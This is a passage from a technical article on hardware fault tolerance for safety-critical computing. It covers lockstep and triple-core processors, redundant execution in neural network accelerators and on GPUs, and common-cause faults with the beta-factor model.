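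After an ordinary error, the processor has to bring the deviating core back in step with the other two. An interrupt makes all three cores write out their 113 registers, which pass through the voter into ECC-protected memory. The hardware then resets the cores, and they reload the voted values and continue at the same instruction. This takes 2,351 clock cycles, or less than 8 microseconds at 300 MHz, while a dual-core processor typically needs milliseconds to recover. Software can also postpone the procedure until an urgent task has finished, since the two good cores still check each other. If one core keeps failing, the processor treats the fault as permanent and continues with the other two. Recovery takes fewer cycles in smaller designs, with 600 in *SentryCore* and up to 700 in *Trikarenos*.

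A rough calculation shows how much a third core helps. Suppose each core outputs λ errors per hour, independently of the others, and recovery takes r hours. A pair has to stop or restart at a rate of 2λ. Three cores lose their majority only if a second core fails while the first is recovering, which happens at a rate of about 3λ × 2λr = 6λ²r. With one error per core every 1,000 hours and a recovery time of 8 microseconds, the pair stops every 500 hours and the trio every 75 trillion hours. The second figure is not credible as a forecast because it leaves out faults that hit several cores at once, errors that sit undetected in a register, and faults in the voter.

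The processor designed by Iturbe and colleagues can resynchronise all its cores at regular intervals, which clears hidden errors before another occurs. When they injected faults into the unit that contains the voter and the recovery logic, about 2% made the unit malfunction, and the processor eventually entered its fail-safe state. In the whole design, 115 flip-flops remained critical, compared with more than 7,800 potentially vulnerable flip-flops in a single core.

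### From telephone exchanges to car microcontrollers

The DMS-100 cost about $2 million in 1980 money, and its two processors together needed around 500 chips. By 2011 a lockstep pair fitted into a microcontroller costing $5 to $30. That September, Texas Instruments' *TI helps developers make the world safer* (2011) announced the Hercules platform, whose faster families pair two Arm Cortex-R4F cores and protect flash memory and RAM with ECC. Infineon followed in May 2012 with AURIX, which its *Safety Joins Performance* (2012) describes as a family for brakes, steering, airbags and engines. AURIX chips had up to three of Infineon's own TriCore processors, up to two of them with lockstep. In the next generation, the TC3xx, Infineon gave four of the six cores a lockstep partner. Infineon's *New high-performance microcontroller* (2024) introduced the first chip of the newest family, the TC4x.

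Lockstep pairs are now the usual basis for ASIL D components in cars, according to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023). Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) report in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* that Andes Technology's D45-SE, a dual-core lockstep RISC-V processor, obtained ASIL D certification in 2025.

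Lockstep microcontrollers are better suited to controlling brakes than to processing images. A 180 MHz Hercules that performed one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle would take about 0.2 seconds per image to run Mali's small zebra crossing detector, and most automotive networks are far larger. Car makers therefore tend to run the network on a bigger chip with a lockstep microcontroller beside it. Abella and colleagues name two such platforms, Intel Go and NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin, which both use an AURIX as the microcontroller. The AURIX can monitor the bigger chip and bring the car into a safe state, but its lockstep covers only its own calculations. The network's multiplications run on an accelerator outside the sphere of replication, so the accelerator needs duplication or some other check of its own.

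### Small cores that check a big one

Fast processors reorder their instructions to execute several at once. The circuitry this requires makes them large, so a second copy takes up a lot of chip area. *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses four small, simple cores as checkers.

The big core runs the program, regularly records the contents of its registers, and logs the values it loads and stores. Each small core takes one segment of the program, starts from the recorded registers and executes the instructions again, using the log in place of memory. It compares its stores with the log and its final registers with the next record. If every segment matches and starts from the state in which the previous one ended, the whole run was consistent. The small cores are slower, but they keep up because they work on different segments at the same time.

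| Arrangement | Extra chip area | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Identical second core | over 100% | negligible |
| PEEK with four small cores | 27.3% | 1.6–2.6% |
| Two weaker identical cores with PEEK's total area | same as PEEK | 31–63% |

PEEK increases power consumption by 29.4%, while a full second core more than doubles it. The slowdowns are averages for three standard collections of test programs under Linux. With only two small cores, the programs in one collection took 61% longer, because the big core often had to wait for a small core to become free.

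Earlier designs of this kind checked ordinary programs but not the operating system's kernel. Wang and colleagues found that this left fault coverage below 90%, which they give as the requirement for ASIL B, on nearly all the embedded test programs. PEEK checks the kernel too. The team injected between 50,000 and 100,000 faults per program into a gate-level model of the big core. PEEK detected more than 65% of them, about 30% had no effect, and less than 2% crashed the system before PEEK detected them. The team reports no silent corruption. They injected the faults into storage and arithmetic units that make up over 80% of the core's area, excluding its branch predictor, and don't list the circuits that copy data to the checkers among these units.

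Detection usually took one to two microseconds. A wrong value can leave the big core in that time, whereas SafeLS would have held it back. This hardly matters where the system has milliseconds to correct a command. The savings also depend on the big core being much larger than its checkers. On the test chip, which has a smaller main core and two checkers, the checkers add 52% to the area and 58% to the power. For a core as simple as those in most microcontrollers, a checker would be about the same size as the core, so ordinary lockstep is the easier choice.

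### Five faults and what lockstep makes of them

Lockstep was designed to catch faults such as a flipped register bit, but it detects only those that reach the core's outputs. *On-Demand Redundancy Grouping* (2022) notes that in Arm's triple-core design, the voter detects a fault once it reaches the core's interface. Iturbe and colleagues measured how often faults reach the outputs in a simulated Cortex-R5 pair running seven automotive test programs, with more than a million injected faults per program. At most 5.6% of the bit flips did, after 683 clock cycles on average and sometimes after tens of thousands. Up to 14.72% were still hidden in the core's registers at the end of the run. Most of the others had disappeared without doing harm. Permanent faults were easier to detect, with up to 46% reaching the outputs and hardly any staying hidden. But a broken circuit that the program isn't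 using produces no difference to compare, so Texas Instruments adds a built-in self-test that exercises the processor's logic at start-up or in short slices during operation.

The comparator also raises false alarms. A bit flip in the circuit that predicts the next instruction usually delays the core only slightly, because the core corrects wrong predictions anyway. The other core isn't delayed, so the outputs differ and the machine may stop even though every result was correct.

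Lockstep cannot detect a weight that changes in memory before both cores read it. If B's first weight in the two-class example has flipped from 1 to 65, both cores calculate the same wrong score, B wins, and the comparator finds no difference. ECC catches this flip if it happened after the memory stored the weight with its extra bits. If the weight was already wrong when the device received it, the ECC bits match the wrong value, and only a comparison with the released model, for instance through a checksum, can detect the change. Like lockstep, PEEK misses weights that changed before they were read, because its small cores take the loaded weight from the big core's log.

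Lockstep also misses software bugs, for a similar reason. The vendor routine that wrote past the end of its memory on Yadav's ESP32-S3 would write the same value to the same address on both cores, so the comparison would not detect the error. Such a bug might still crash the program or trip a memory protection unit. Safety engineers class bugs as systematic faults and deal with them through careful development and testing.

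If a faulty comparator is stuck at "different", the machine stops and someone repairs it. If it is stuck at "equal", everything appears normal until a core also fails, perhaps years later, so the comparator needs its own tests. On one Hercules chip, the comparator module feeds itself test patterns, but its error signal is off during the test (Texas Instruments, 2022). Another family of the company's microcontrollers avoids this gap with two comparators, one of which keeps working while the other runs its test. Texas Instruments (2023) also warns that software has to switch the comparison on after every processor reset. If the start-up code omits that step, the cores run without being compared, even if all the hardware works. Microchip lets software inject a false mismatch, which should trigger a reset and so tests the chip's reaction as well as the comparator.

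Comparing executions cannot reveal that a network was badly trained. If Mali's detector gave a wrong answer, both cores of a lockstep pair would calculate the same wrong answer and raise no alarm. Adding a third core and taking a majority vote would not help, because all three would agree. Car safety standards also treat hardware faults and misjudgments separately. As Andreasyan and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 deals with random hardware faults, while ISO 21448 covers perception systems that work as built but still misjudge the scene.

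## Duplicated calculation inside neural network accelerators

A lockstep microcontroller does not check the network's multiplications when they run on a separate accelerator. Building two accelerators and comparing their outputs, as is done with lockstep processor cores, would check them but cost much more. Several designs therefore do the same work twice on a single accelerator or on units already on the chip.

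### Why a second accelerator costs so much

Lockstep is practical in a microcontroller because the copied part is small. Each core does roughly one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. In an accelerator, most of the circuit would need copying. Matsubara (2021), in *High Reliable and Performance Deep Learning Accelerator for ADAS and Autonomous Driving*, describes a Renesas car chip with 13,824 multiply-accumulate units in a single accelerator. Matsubara calls plain lockstep for such an accelerator "not practical" because of the extra area and power.

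Repeating the work on whole accelerators also takes energy and computing time. An FPGA design by Syed and colleagues has three identical accelerators, which can work on separate tasks or all repeat the same one. Running the same task on all three raised the time per task from 5.21 to 15.7 microseconds and the energy from 9.8 to 29.9 microjoules, according to figures quoted in *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026).

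The parts of an accelerator don't all need the same protection, however. The arithmetic array does the multiplications and additions. The controller decides which data the array processes next and when a loop ends. The memory interface fetches inputs and weights and writes the results back. In Safe-NEureka, the accelerator that Tedeschi and colleagues designed, each part has its own safeguard:

| Part | Share of the accelerator's area | Protection | Growth of this part |
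|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic array | about 86% | one half repeats the other's work | 6% |
| Controller | about 10% | three copies and a majority vote | 240% |
| Memory interface | about 4% | ECC | 19% |

Safe-NEureka is 15% larger overall than NEureka, the unprotected open-source accelerator on which it is based. The controller accounts for roughly half of the increase, although it made up only 3 or 4% of the original. A complete second array would have added around 90% to the original's size.

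Keeping three copies of the controller is worthwhile because its signals go to every part of the array. When the team flipped bits in NEureka's unprotected controller, the flips that had any effect mostly produced wrong results and seldom made the accelerator hang. For example, a corrupted counter can end a loop too early, so the accelerator skips part of the calculation and then continues normally.

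### Safe-NEureka: one array used as two halves

Safe-NEureka, from the University of Bologna, ETH Zurich and the Italian chip research foundation Chips-IT, is meant for small satellites in low orbit, where one computer handles both collision avoidance and the removal of cloudy photographs before transmission. A wrong result during collision avoidance could lead to the loss of the satellite. An occasional error in sorting photographs does little harm, but speed matters for that task.

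The array is a 4 × 4 grid of processing elements, each of which calculates one pixel of a layer's output. Safe-NEureka divides this grid into two 4 × 2 halves, which calculate different tiles (small blocks of the output) in performance mode and the same tile in redundant mode. A processor on the chip sets the mode by writing to a register while the accelerator is idle, and the program that runs the network needs no other change.

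In redundant mode, the accelerator processes a tile as follows:

1. The memory interface reads the inputs once and sends them to both halves. A buffer delays them by one clock cycle for the second half, as in a lockstep processor.
2. Both halves multiply the inputs by the weights, which the accelerator broadcasts to all processing elements in either mode.
3. A second buffer delays the first half's results by one cycle to line them up with the second half's.
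4. A checker compares the results bit by bit. If they match, the accelerator writes them to memory and moves on to the next tile.
5. If any bit differs, the accelerator records the error, discards both results and calculates the tile again, starting with the inputs.

The accelerator has two copies of the unit that calculates memory addresses, so it can return to the start of a tile if the results fail the check. One copy advances through the calculation while the other stays at the start of the tile until the results pass. In performance mode, each half uses one copy for its own tile, so saving the starting position this way needs little extra hardware.

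Both halves use integers and follow the same steps, so the comparison can check for identical bits. It works for any network the accelerator can run because it doesn't depend on knowing which values are plausible. Like lockstep, it misses errors in data that both halves share, such as a weight that was already wrong when it was stored in memory.

Tedeschi and colleagues completed a layout for a 12-nanometre manufacturing process, but the performance figures come from simulation. They measured the costs on a 3 × 3 convolution, a layer that calculates each output pixel from a 3 × 3 patch of the input:

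| | Original NEureka | Performance mode | Redundant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the layer | 20.4 µs | 21.4 µs | 38.9 µs |
| Power | 218.5 mW | 234.7 mW | 241.7 mW |
| Energy for the layer | 4.45 µJ | 5.0 µJ | 9.4 µJ |

Compared with the original, redundant mode lowers throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%. Power rises by only about 11%, because all 16 processing elements were busy in the original too. Energy more than doubles, mainly because the layer takes nearly twice as long. Comparing the redundant results takes only 24 of about 19,500 clock cycles. In performance mode, throughput falls by 5% and energy efficiency by 11%, even with the redundancy off. ECC and the triplicated controller stay active in that mode, but nothing checks the arithmetic.

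Redundant mode is still fast for small networks. The team simulated two standard benchmarks for tiny devices, including the work that the accelerator leaves to the processor cores. With redundancy on, a network for 96 × 96 pixel images took 5.22 milliseconds and a smaller image classifier took 1.83 milliseconds. A camera that delivers 25 images per second leaves 40 milliseconds for each, so either network could run twice on every image with time to spare.

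### Recovering from a mismatch

Recalculating a tile takes a fixed number of clock cycles for a given type of layer and number of input channels (the separate images that the previous layer passes on). For a 3 × 3 convolution, it takes 330 cycles for up to 32 channels and 300 more for each additional 32. The layer in the table has 256 channels, so a retry takes 2,430 cycles. That is about 5 microseconds at 500 MHz, or roughly an eighth of the time for the whole layer.

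Alternatively, software can clear the accelerator and restart the layer. Tedeschi and colleagues compared the two methods at rising fault rates. Throughput halved at about 2,000 faults per second with the software restart and at about a million per second with tile-by-tile recovery. Neither rate is realistic, since the highest rate they quote for space, during an extreme solar event in geostationary orbit, is about 0.01 flips per stored bit per day. At that rate, a circuit with a million stored bits would have a flip about every nine seconds, and a software restart would hardly affect the average speed. The stronger argument for tile-by-tile recovery is that its delay is short and known in advance, which helps a system with a fixed deadline.

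Retrying a calculation can't repair a permanent fault, such as a broken transistor in a processing element. The accelerator keeps retrying as long as the results don't match, so an external monitor, such as a watchdog timer, has to end the loop and put the system into a safe state.

### The faults that got through

To measure the protection, the team injected 100,000 faults per test into a gate-level model, one per run. Some faults flipped a stored bit and others disturbed a logic signal for one clock cycle. In the original NEureka, between 6.5% and 7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result in memory, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% in Safe-NEureka's redundant mode. The team reports about 96% fewer faulty executions. Recalculation corrected every error that the checker detected.

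Hangs made up less than 1% of the remaining failures, or one or two runs in 100,000. A watchdog timer could catch these. Almost all the other failures put wrong data into memory and came from faults in the voters behind the three controllers or in the ECC circuits. This fits the design, because both halves receive the same voted control signals, so a wrong signal from a voter can cause the same mistake in both and leave their results in agreement.

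The 96% reduction is per fault. An inference in redundant mode takes almost twice as long on a circuit that is 15% larger, so radiation has about 2.2 times as many chances to cause a fault. The risk of a wrong result per inference therefore falls by roughly 91%. The tests included no permanent faults and no runs with more than one fault, so they provide little evidence about ageing chips.

### Two other ways to repeat the work

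*RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) describes a related accelerator that avoids the weak point at the voters. It multiplies matrices of 16-bit floating-point numbers in an array of 12 rows and 4 columns. In its fault-tolerant mode, pairs of neighbouring rows calculate the same result, which halves the speed. The two rows in each pair take their signals from different copies of the controller, so a wrong control signal reaches only one of them and their results differ. Each processing element also checks a parity bit to detect weights that changed while being broadcast.

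Wiese and colleagues injected a million faults into each of three versions:

| Version | Extra area | Faults that led to a wrong result or a hang |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | none | 7.08% |
| Data protected | 2.3% | 0.65% |
| Data and control protected | 25.2% | none observed |

Protecting the data removed about nine tenths of the failures for very little area. Removing the last tenth took ten times as much area, because control circuits fill a large part of such a small accelerator. The team expects the relative area overhead to fall considerably in larger arrays. The zero in the last row isn't directly comparable with Safe-NEureka's 0.2%, since Wiese and colleagues injected faults only into logic signals and left out the clock and reset networks.

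The strict comparison probably also caused many unnecessary repeats. The fully protected version repeated the calculation after 12.6% of the faults, although only 7.1% had caused a failure in the unprotected version. The two figures aren't exactly comparable because the circuits differ. Each repeat redoes more work here than in Safe-NEureka because the accelerator restarts the whole matrix multiplication.

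In *The ZuSE-KI-Mobil AI Accelerator SoC* (2023), Kempf, Hoefer and colleagues proposed a way to catch permanent faults as well. Their accelerator for cars and drones calculates each result twice, a few clock cycles apart, and holds back the first result until it can compare the two. It swaps neighbouring rows and columns for the second run, because a broken multiplier would give the same wrong product if it repeated the same calculation. If one element is broken, it gets result A wrong in the first run and result B wrong in the second, while its healthy neighbour calculates the other one correctly each time, so both comparisons fail.

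This accelerator can turn redundancy on and off for each layer of a network, so a designer can protect only the layers where faults are most likely to change the output. The paper does not report measurements of the overhead. *FORTALESA* (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, 2025) likewise describes a systolic array that can switch between three execution modes while in use.

### What Renesas and Synopsys offer

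Commercial designs are harder to judge because most of the public information comes from the makers. In February 2021, Renesas announced its mechanism for the R-Car V3U, a chip for driver assistance and automated driving. The chip has three identical accelerators, and software can pair two of them when a task needs checking. According to Matsubara, a data-transfer unit loads the same data into the separate memories of both accelerators, and both run the same network. The unit then compares the finished results, treats any difference as a fault, and stores only the first accelerator's result. This is loosely coupled lockstep, whereas Safe-NEureka checks every tile.

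Renesas pairs the accelerators only for tasks rated ASIL D, in which a network combines the results from several sensors into a model of the car's surroundings. Recognising objects in camera images is rated ASIL B and takes up most of the computing time. The accelerators work separately on this task, so the pairing doesn't protect the camera networks. The chip loses a third of its capacity while two accelerators are paired. If they are paired a tenth of the time, the average loss is about 3%. Renesas says in its press release that it expects most of the chip's signal processing to meet the ASIL D targets through a combination of safety mechanisms, but it doesn't publish the share of accelerator faults that the pairing detects.

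The NPX6FS is a family of accelerators that chip makers can license for their own chips. Synopsys developed it and has since sold its processor business to GlobalFoundries, which markets the family through MIPS. Its versions have from 1,024 to 98,304 multiply-accumulate units. MIPS describes them as ready for ASIL B or D and lists lockstep "for safety-critical modules", watchdog timers, safety monitors and software tests. It says these features have no significant effect on performance, power or area.

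If that is true, the lockstep can't include a second copy of the multiplier array, because the copy would add far too much area. A separate MIPS product overview mentions a dual-core lockstep processor and a self-checking safety monitor, which suggests that mainly the control circuits are duplicated. Software tests can find a broken multiplier when they next run, but not a particle strike that corrupts a single inference. MIPS publishes no figures on how well the other mechanisms would detect such errors in the array.

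The EV7xFS vision processors, an older family from the same business, have a "hybrid" option. Synopsys' *DesignWare IP Datasheet* (2026) describes it as letting users choose between ASIL B and ASIL D configurations in software after the chip has been made, trading performance for safety. The datasheet doesn't list how much performance is lost in the stricter ASIL D configuration.

### Is lockstep impractical for accelerators?

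In the Siemens post *Functional Safety Whitepaper*, Boorom (2026) calls lockstep and periodic software tests impractical for AI accelerators. The post recommends selective redundancy, statistical monitoring and graceful degradation (continuing with reduced performance after a fault). This is a vendor statement too, since Siemens offers modelling and emulation tools for designing such safety architectures. Its claim about software tests conflicts with MIPS's account, in which optional software tests help the NPX6FS to reach ASIL B.

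Boorom's claim about lockstep is convincing for a large accelerator with a permanent second copy. Matsubara rejects that arrangement for the same reasons. Arteris' *Achieving ASIL Compliance in Automotive AI Systems*, another vendor document, says reaching ASIL D within an accelerator would be "extremely expensive". But Safe-NEureka and the Renesas chip compare complete executions without permanently reserving hardware for the second one. If this counts as selective redundancy, the disagreement is partly about terminology.

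For switchable designs, the cost depends mainly on how much of the work needs checking. The measurements from Safe-NEureka's 3 × 3 layer allow a rough estimate. If a share s of the work runs in redundant mode, the total time relative to the original accelerator is 1.05 × (1 − s) + 1.91 × s. The energy follows in the same way:

| Share of work checked | Extra time | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 12% |
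| 10% | 14% | 22% |
| 50% | 48% | 62% |
| all | 91% | 111% |

Checking everything is practical if the accelerator would otherwise be idle and the device can supply the energy. This is true of many small classifiers in factories, where a sorting machine may need only a few decisions per second. It is much less likely in a car whose accelerator is already busy with several cameras. If Renesas paired the accelerators on its chip to check all their work, two would do the work of one and the third would have no partner. The theoretical peak would drop from 66 to 22 trillion operations per second. To restore the lost speed, the company would need more accelerators, which would add the area and heat it wanted to avoid.

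Array size alone is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of redundancy. A permanent second copy requires more hardware in a larger array, but switchable redundancy can add relatively less overhead because the protected control circuits take up a smaller share of the chip. Boorom's claim applies best to a large accelerator that runs close to its limit and needs every result checked.

Most car makers currently avoid the problem by not relying on the accelerator for the highest safety level, ASIL D. Arteris reports that they usually leave it outside the ASIL D part of the system and use a separate safety processor to check whether its outputs are reasonable. This processor might block a sharp turn at motorway speed. It is less useful against a fault that makes the network miss a pedestrian, because driving straight on looks reasonable if the road appears empty.

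## Independence: how two copies can make the same mistake

Comparing two executions reveals a fault only if the results differ. Suppose two identical cores run the two-class network from the first section on the input (2, 7), for which class A should score 24 and class B 23. Neither core is delayed, so both store A's score in the same clock cycle. The supply voltage drops during that cycle, and the bit worth 8 arrives too late in both cores. Both therefore store binary 10000, which is 16, instead of 11000, which is 24, and report class B. The comparator finds no difference, so the device acts on the wrong answer.

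A common-cause fault is a single event, such as a voltage drop, that disturbs both copies of a redundant system. Sarraseca and colleagues point out that a fault in the clock or power signals can reach every copy. Two cores on the same chip can also both be affected by heat or by interference between neighbouring wires. The general remedy is diverse redundancy, which means arranging the copies so that one event can't cause the same error in both. Under ISO 26262, two ASIL B cores can together reach ASIL D only if the designer shows that they are sufficiently independent.

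The opening example is close to the worst case, because both cores must react to the drop in exactly the same way. Tummeltshammer and Steininger (2009), in *Power supply induced common cause faults*, tested how realistic this is by disturbing the power supply of three dual-core processors, one on an FPGA and two on commercial chips. They found that a dual-core design without countermeasures was vulnerable. Steininger and Tummeltshammer (2011), in *Replicated processors on a single die*, concluded that the effects must coincide very closely in place and time to produce identical outputs, which is unlikely when the cause is heat. Even small differences between the cores made identical errors far less likely.

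### Delay, distance and different designs

The cheapest way to make two cores differ is to delay one of them. With a delay of two clock cycles, the second core is still running earlier calculations when the voltage drops. It calculates A's score two cycles later, at normal voltage, and gets 24. The comparator receives 16 and 24 and raises the alarm.

If the voltage stays low for three cycles, longer than the delay, it is still low when the second core calculates A's score, and both cores may store 16. The delay still helps because the drop affects five steps of the program, but only A's score in both cores. Of the other four steps, the first core completes two before the drop and the second core repeats two after it, so an error in any of the four causes a mismatch. The drop goes undetected only if it upsets A's score and no other calculation, which is possible because low voltage affects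 the slowest calculations first.

The delay requires little more than a buffer, as in the design that EEJournal (2017) describes. In their experiments, Tummeltshammer and Steininger found that a delay was particularly effective, as was a voltage monitor combined with larger timing margins. Larger margins give signals more time to arrive but usually require a slower clock.

A delay does not protect against a permanent defect that both cores share, such as a weak spot that manufacturing leaves at the same place in each. Arranging the second core's circuits differently on the chip or placing it further away can help, but takes extra design work and sometimes area. Two separate chips are less exposed to shared faults than two cores on one chip, but they cost more and often still share a power supply. Giving each chip its own supply is often too expensive.

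Using two different designs gives the most protection but costs the most. NVIDIA's Xavier driving platform, for example, can run different software for the same task on its main processor, its graphics processor and two kinds of accelerator. The manufacturer or its customer has to develop and verify each version. Abella and colleagues suggest a cheaper variant, in which a small, lower-precision accelerator checks the large one's results for big deviations. Two different designs rarely produce exactly the same bits, even when both work correctly, and the same is true of two copies that receive slightly altered inputs. The comparison therefore has to accept some variation, as *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes for camera-based object detection.

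Different designs don't fail independently either. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which separate programmers solved the same problem. Using two programs instead of one typically made failures 10 to 100 times rarer. If each program fails once in 1,000 uses, both would fail together once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate developers make similar mistakes. These experiments concern design mistakes rather than hardware faults, but a pair of different networks is exposed to both.

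An update can also weaken the protection that a second network provides, even if it makes the first network more accurate. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks in network traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test cases, the retrained network got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If the second network already failed on some of those cases, both networks would now fail on them.

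### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate the risk from common-cause faults. If each copy has a fault rate λ, and a fraction β of that rate comes from events that affect both copies, then shared faults occur at a rate of βλ. Engineers usually measure these rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

If λ = 200 FIT (2 × 10⁻⁷ faults per hour) and β = 1%, shared faults occur at a rate of 2 FIT, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

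Two independent faults are dangerous only if the second comes before the system has dealt with the first. Suppose this takes up to T = 1 hour. The first fault can occur in either copy, so its rate is 2λ. The probability that the other copy also develops a fault within the next hour is about λT. The rate of such pairs is the product:

2λ × λT = 2λ²T = 2 × (2 × 10⁻⁷)² × 1 = 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour

Shared faults are 25,000 times as frequent as independent pairs. (The gap is slightly larger with the exact independent rate, 0.99λ.) A million devices running all year would have about 18 shared faults per year, but only one independent pair every 1,400 years. Independent pairs therefore hardly matter once a system has two copies and deals with faults quickly. Halving either λ or β would halve the rate of shared faults.

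A third copy doesn't solve the problem of shared faults. In the formulas from the slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), going from two copies (one-out-of-two) to three (two-out-of-three) triples the term for independent faults and leaves the terms for shared faults unchanged. The figure of 75 trillion hours for three cores in the section on lockstep excludes shared faults. If each core had an error every 1,000 hours and only 1% of those errors came from shared events, a shared event would occur every 100,000 hours.

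The weak point of the model is β, which is usually an expert estimate rather than a measurement of how often the two copies fail together. The usual method comes from an annex on common-cause failures in part 6 of IEC 61508, the general safety standard for industrial electronics (IEC, 2010). According to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat), an engineer answers 37 questions about eight kinds of protective measures, and the scores add up to a value for β.

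A β of 1% is optimistic for two cores on one chip. *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits*, by Tom Meany of the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the tables in part 6 use values of 1%, 5% or 10%, while the rules for redundancy on a single chip accept any value below 25%. With λ still at 200 FIT, a β of 10% gives 20 FIT of shared faults, and 25% gives 50 FIT.

Experts disagree about whether the 25% limit makes sense. Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, argues that the limit should depend on the fault rate λ and on how many shared faults other checks detect. For the second-highest safety level in IEC 61508, Kanekawa would accept a shared fraction β above 25% if λ is below 400 FIT. This is reasonable because the danger comes from the rate of shared faults, βλ, so a chip with a lower λ can have a higher β. At 400 FIT, a β of 25%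 gives 100 FIT, the most that this level allows.

The product βλ also overstates the danger, because it counts every event that disturbs both copies, while the comparator misses only those that cause the same error in both. If one shared fault in ten did so, the 2 FIT in the example would fall to 0.2 FIT, which is still 2,500 times the rate of independent pairs. For this reason, Tummeltshammer (2009), in *Analysis of common cause faults in dual core architectures*, asked whether the high β values in the standards are too pessimistic for cores with very fast comparison. The later finding that identical errors need a close coincidence suggests that these values are often too pessimistic, at least for faults caused by heat. It doesn't provide a single better value of β, because supply faults and design defects spread in different ways.

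### Running a calculation twice on one graphics processor

Graphics processing units (GPUs) run many of the larger networks in cars. A GPU contains hundreds of identical arithmetic units, so it has enough hardware for two copies of a calculation. But the GPU's own scheduler controls which units do what and when, and NVIDIA doesn't publish the rules its schedulers follow. A programmer can therefore run a calculation twice without knowing whether both copies will use the same broken multiplier.

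A team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center tackled this problem in 2019. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, in *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms*, combine an unmodified GPU with a lockstep microcontroller. The microcontroller puts two copies of the input into the GPU's memory, starts the same program twice, fetches both results and compares them. The team sets three requirements for the copies to count as diverse:

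1. The two copies must not use the same unit to run the same code on the same data. Otherwise a permanent fault could cause the same error in both.
2. If one event disturbs several identical units, their errors must differ. A time offset is the usual way to achieve this.
3. Parts that exist only once, such as buses and interfaces, need their own protection, for example ECC.

Whether the copies use different units depends on the kernel, which in this context means a program that runs on the GPU. NVIDIA groups the arithmetic units into streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and the card in the experiments had six SMs with 128 units each. The team distinguishes three kinds of kernel:

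| Kernel | What happens when it runs twice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The first copy finishes before the second starts, so both may use the same units | Run it on the lockstep microcontroller instead |
| Heavy | One copy needs more than half of the GPU, so the other has to wait and may then use the same units | Rewrite it to use fewer units at once |
| Friendly | Both copies fit and run side by side | Start each copy from its own queue, so that they run on different SMs |

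A short kernel takes a few microseconds on the GPU. Even if the microcontroller is 100 times slower, it usually needs less than a millisecond, which is acceptable for a function that runs every few tens of milliseconds. Developers can turn a heavy kernel into a friendly one by giving each parallel thread more work so that fewer threads run at the same time, but the kernel then takes longer. They can usually sort the kernels in advance, because a car's camera always delivers images of the same size.

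The measured overheads varied greatly. The tests used Rodinia, a standard collection of GPU programs:

- Friendly kernels took less than twice their original time, and most had only a small overhead.
- The one short kernel that came with a version for ordinary processors took about 7 times as long there as on the GPU.
- The two heavy kernels that the team rewrote took about 2.5 times as long as when their two copies simply ran one after the other.

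One of the heavy programs, a nearest-neighbour search, was an extreme case. Before the rewrite, running it twice took 32.5 times as long as running it once, because the doubled data no longer fit in the cache and the microcontroller's side had a large set of results to compare. After the rewrite, it took about 80 times as long. For most programs, the comparison took less than 1% of the time. These figures show how widely the overhead can vary, but they don't predict it for a car's camera network because the collection contains no current image classifier.

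The method separates the two copies more reliably in space than in time. The processor starts them one after the other, and in 100 runs of one program the gap ranged from 9 to 18 microseconds. That is thousands of clock cycles, compared with two or three in a lockstep processor. But nothing on the GPU maintains the gap. If the first copy has to wait for data, the second can catch up, and a voltage drop may then affect the same calculation in both. Alcaide and colleagues assumed that the initial gap would last and left the question for later work. Another uncertainty is the scheduler that assigns work to the SMs. The chip has only one, and users have no documentation from which to judge how it might fail.

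### What a change to the scheduler would add

*High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems*, a companion paper from the same year by Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, proposes small changes to the scheduler to support two rules, HALF and SRRS. With HALF, each copy gets half of the SMs, and the copies start at different times. The team argues that waiting for shared memory can't remove this gap, because the first copy's requests always arrive first. With SRRS, the GPU runs the copies one after the other and starts each on a different SM. If the first copy's blocks of work go to SMs 1, 2, 3 and so on, the second copy's might go to SMs 4, 5, 6 and so on, so no SM does the same piece of work twice. The accelerator by Kempf and colleagues does something similar by swapping rows and columns for its second run.

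The team tried both rules on 11 programs in a GPU simulator and compared them with uncontrolled double execution. HALF made a negligible difference for nine programs and slowed the others by at most 10%. SRRS slowed programs by up to 99%, because those that could have run side by side had to run one after another. It suits short and heavy kernels, which would hardly overlap anyway.

A fault in the scheduler could also remove the diversity without causing a wrong result, for example by sending both copies to the same SM. The outputs would still match, so nobody would notice until a later fault in that SM corrupted both copies. The scheduler therefore needs regular tests, as does the comparator in a lockstep processor.

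Programs could not follow either rule on a real GPU in 2019, because NVIDIA's CUDA software gave them no control over which SMs they used. The team could therefore imitate only the timing of SRRS. Running the kernels twice in this way had little effect on total running time except in two programs, mainly because the kernels accounted for a small part of that time. An image classifier that keeps the GPU busy most of the time would slow down more, as those two programs did.

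### Intel GPUs and newer software

Andriotis, Serrano Cases and colleagues (2023), a group that included members of the Barcelona team, used software alone to control where each copy runs. Their method, presented in *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs*, guarantees that the two copies of each thread run on physically different execution units. They describe the earlier solutions for NVIDIA GPUs as having only limited guarantees.

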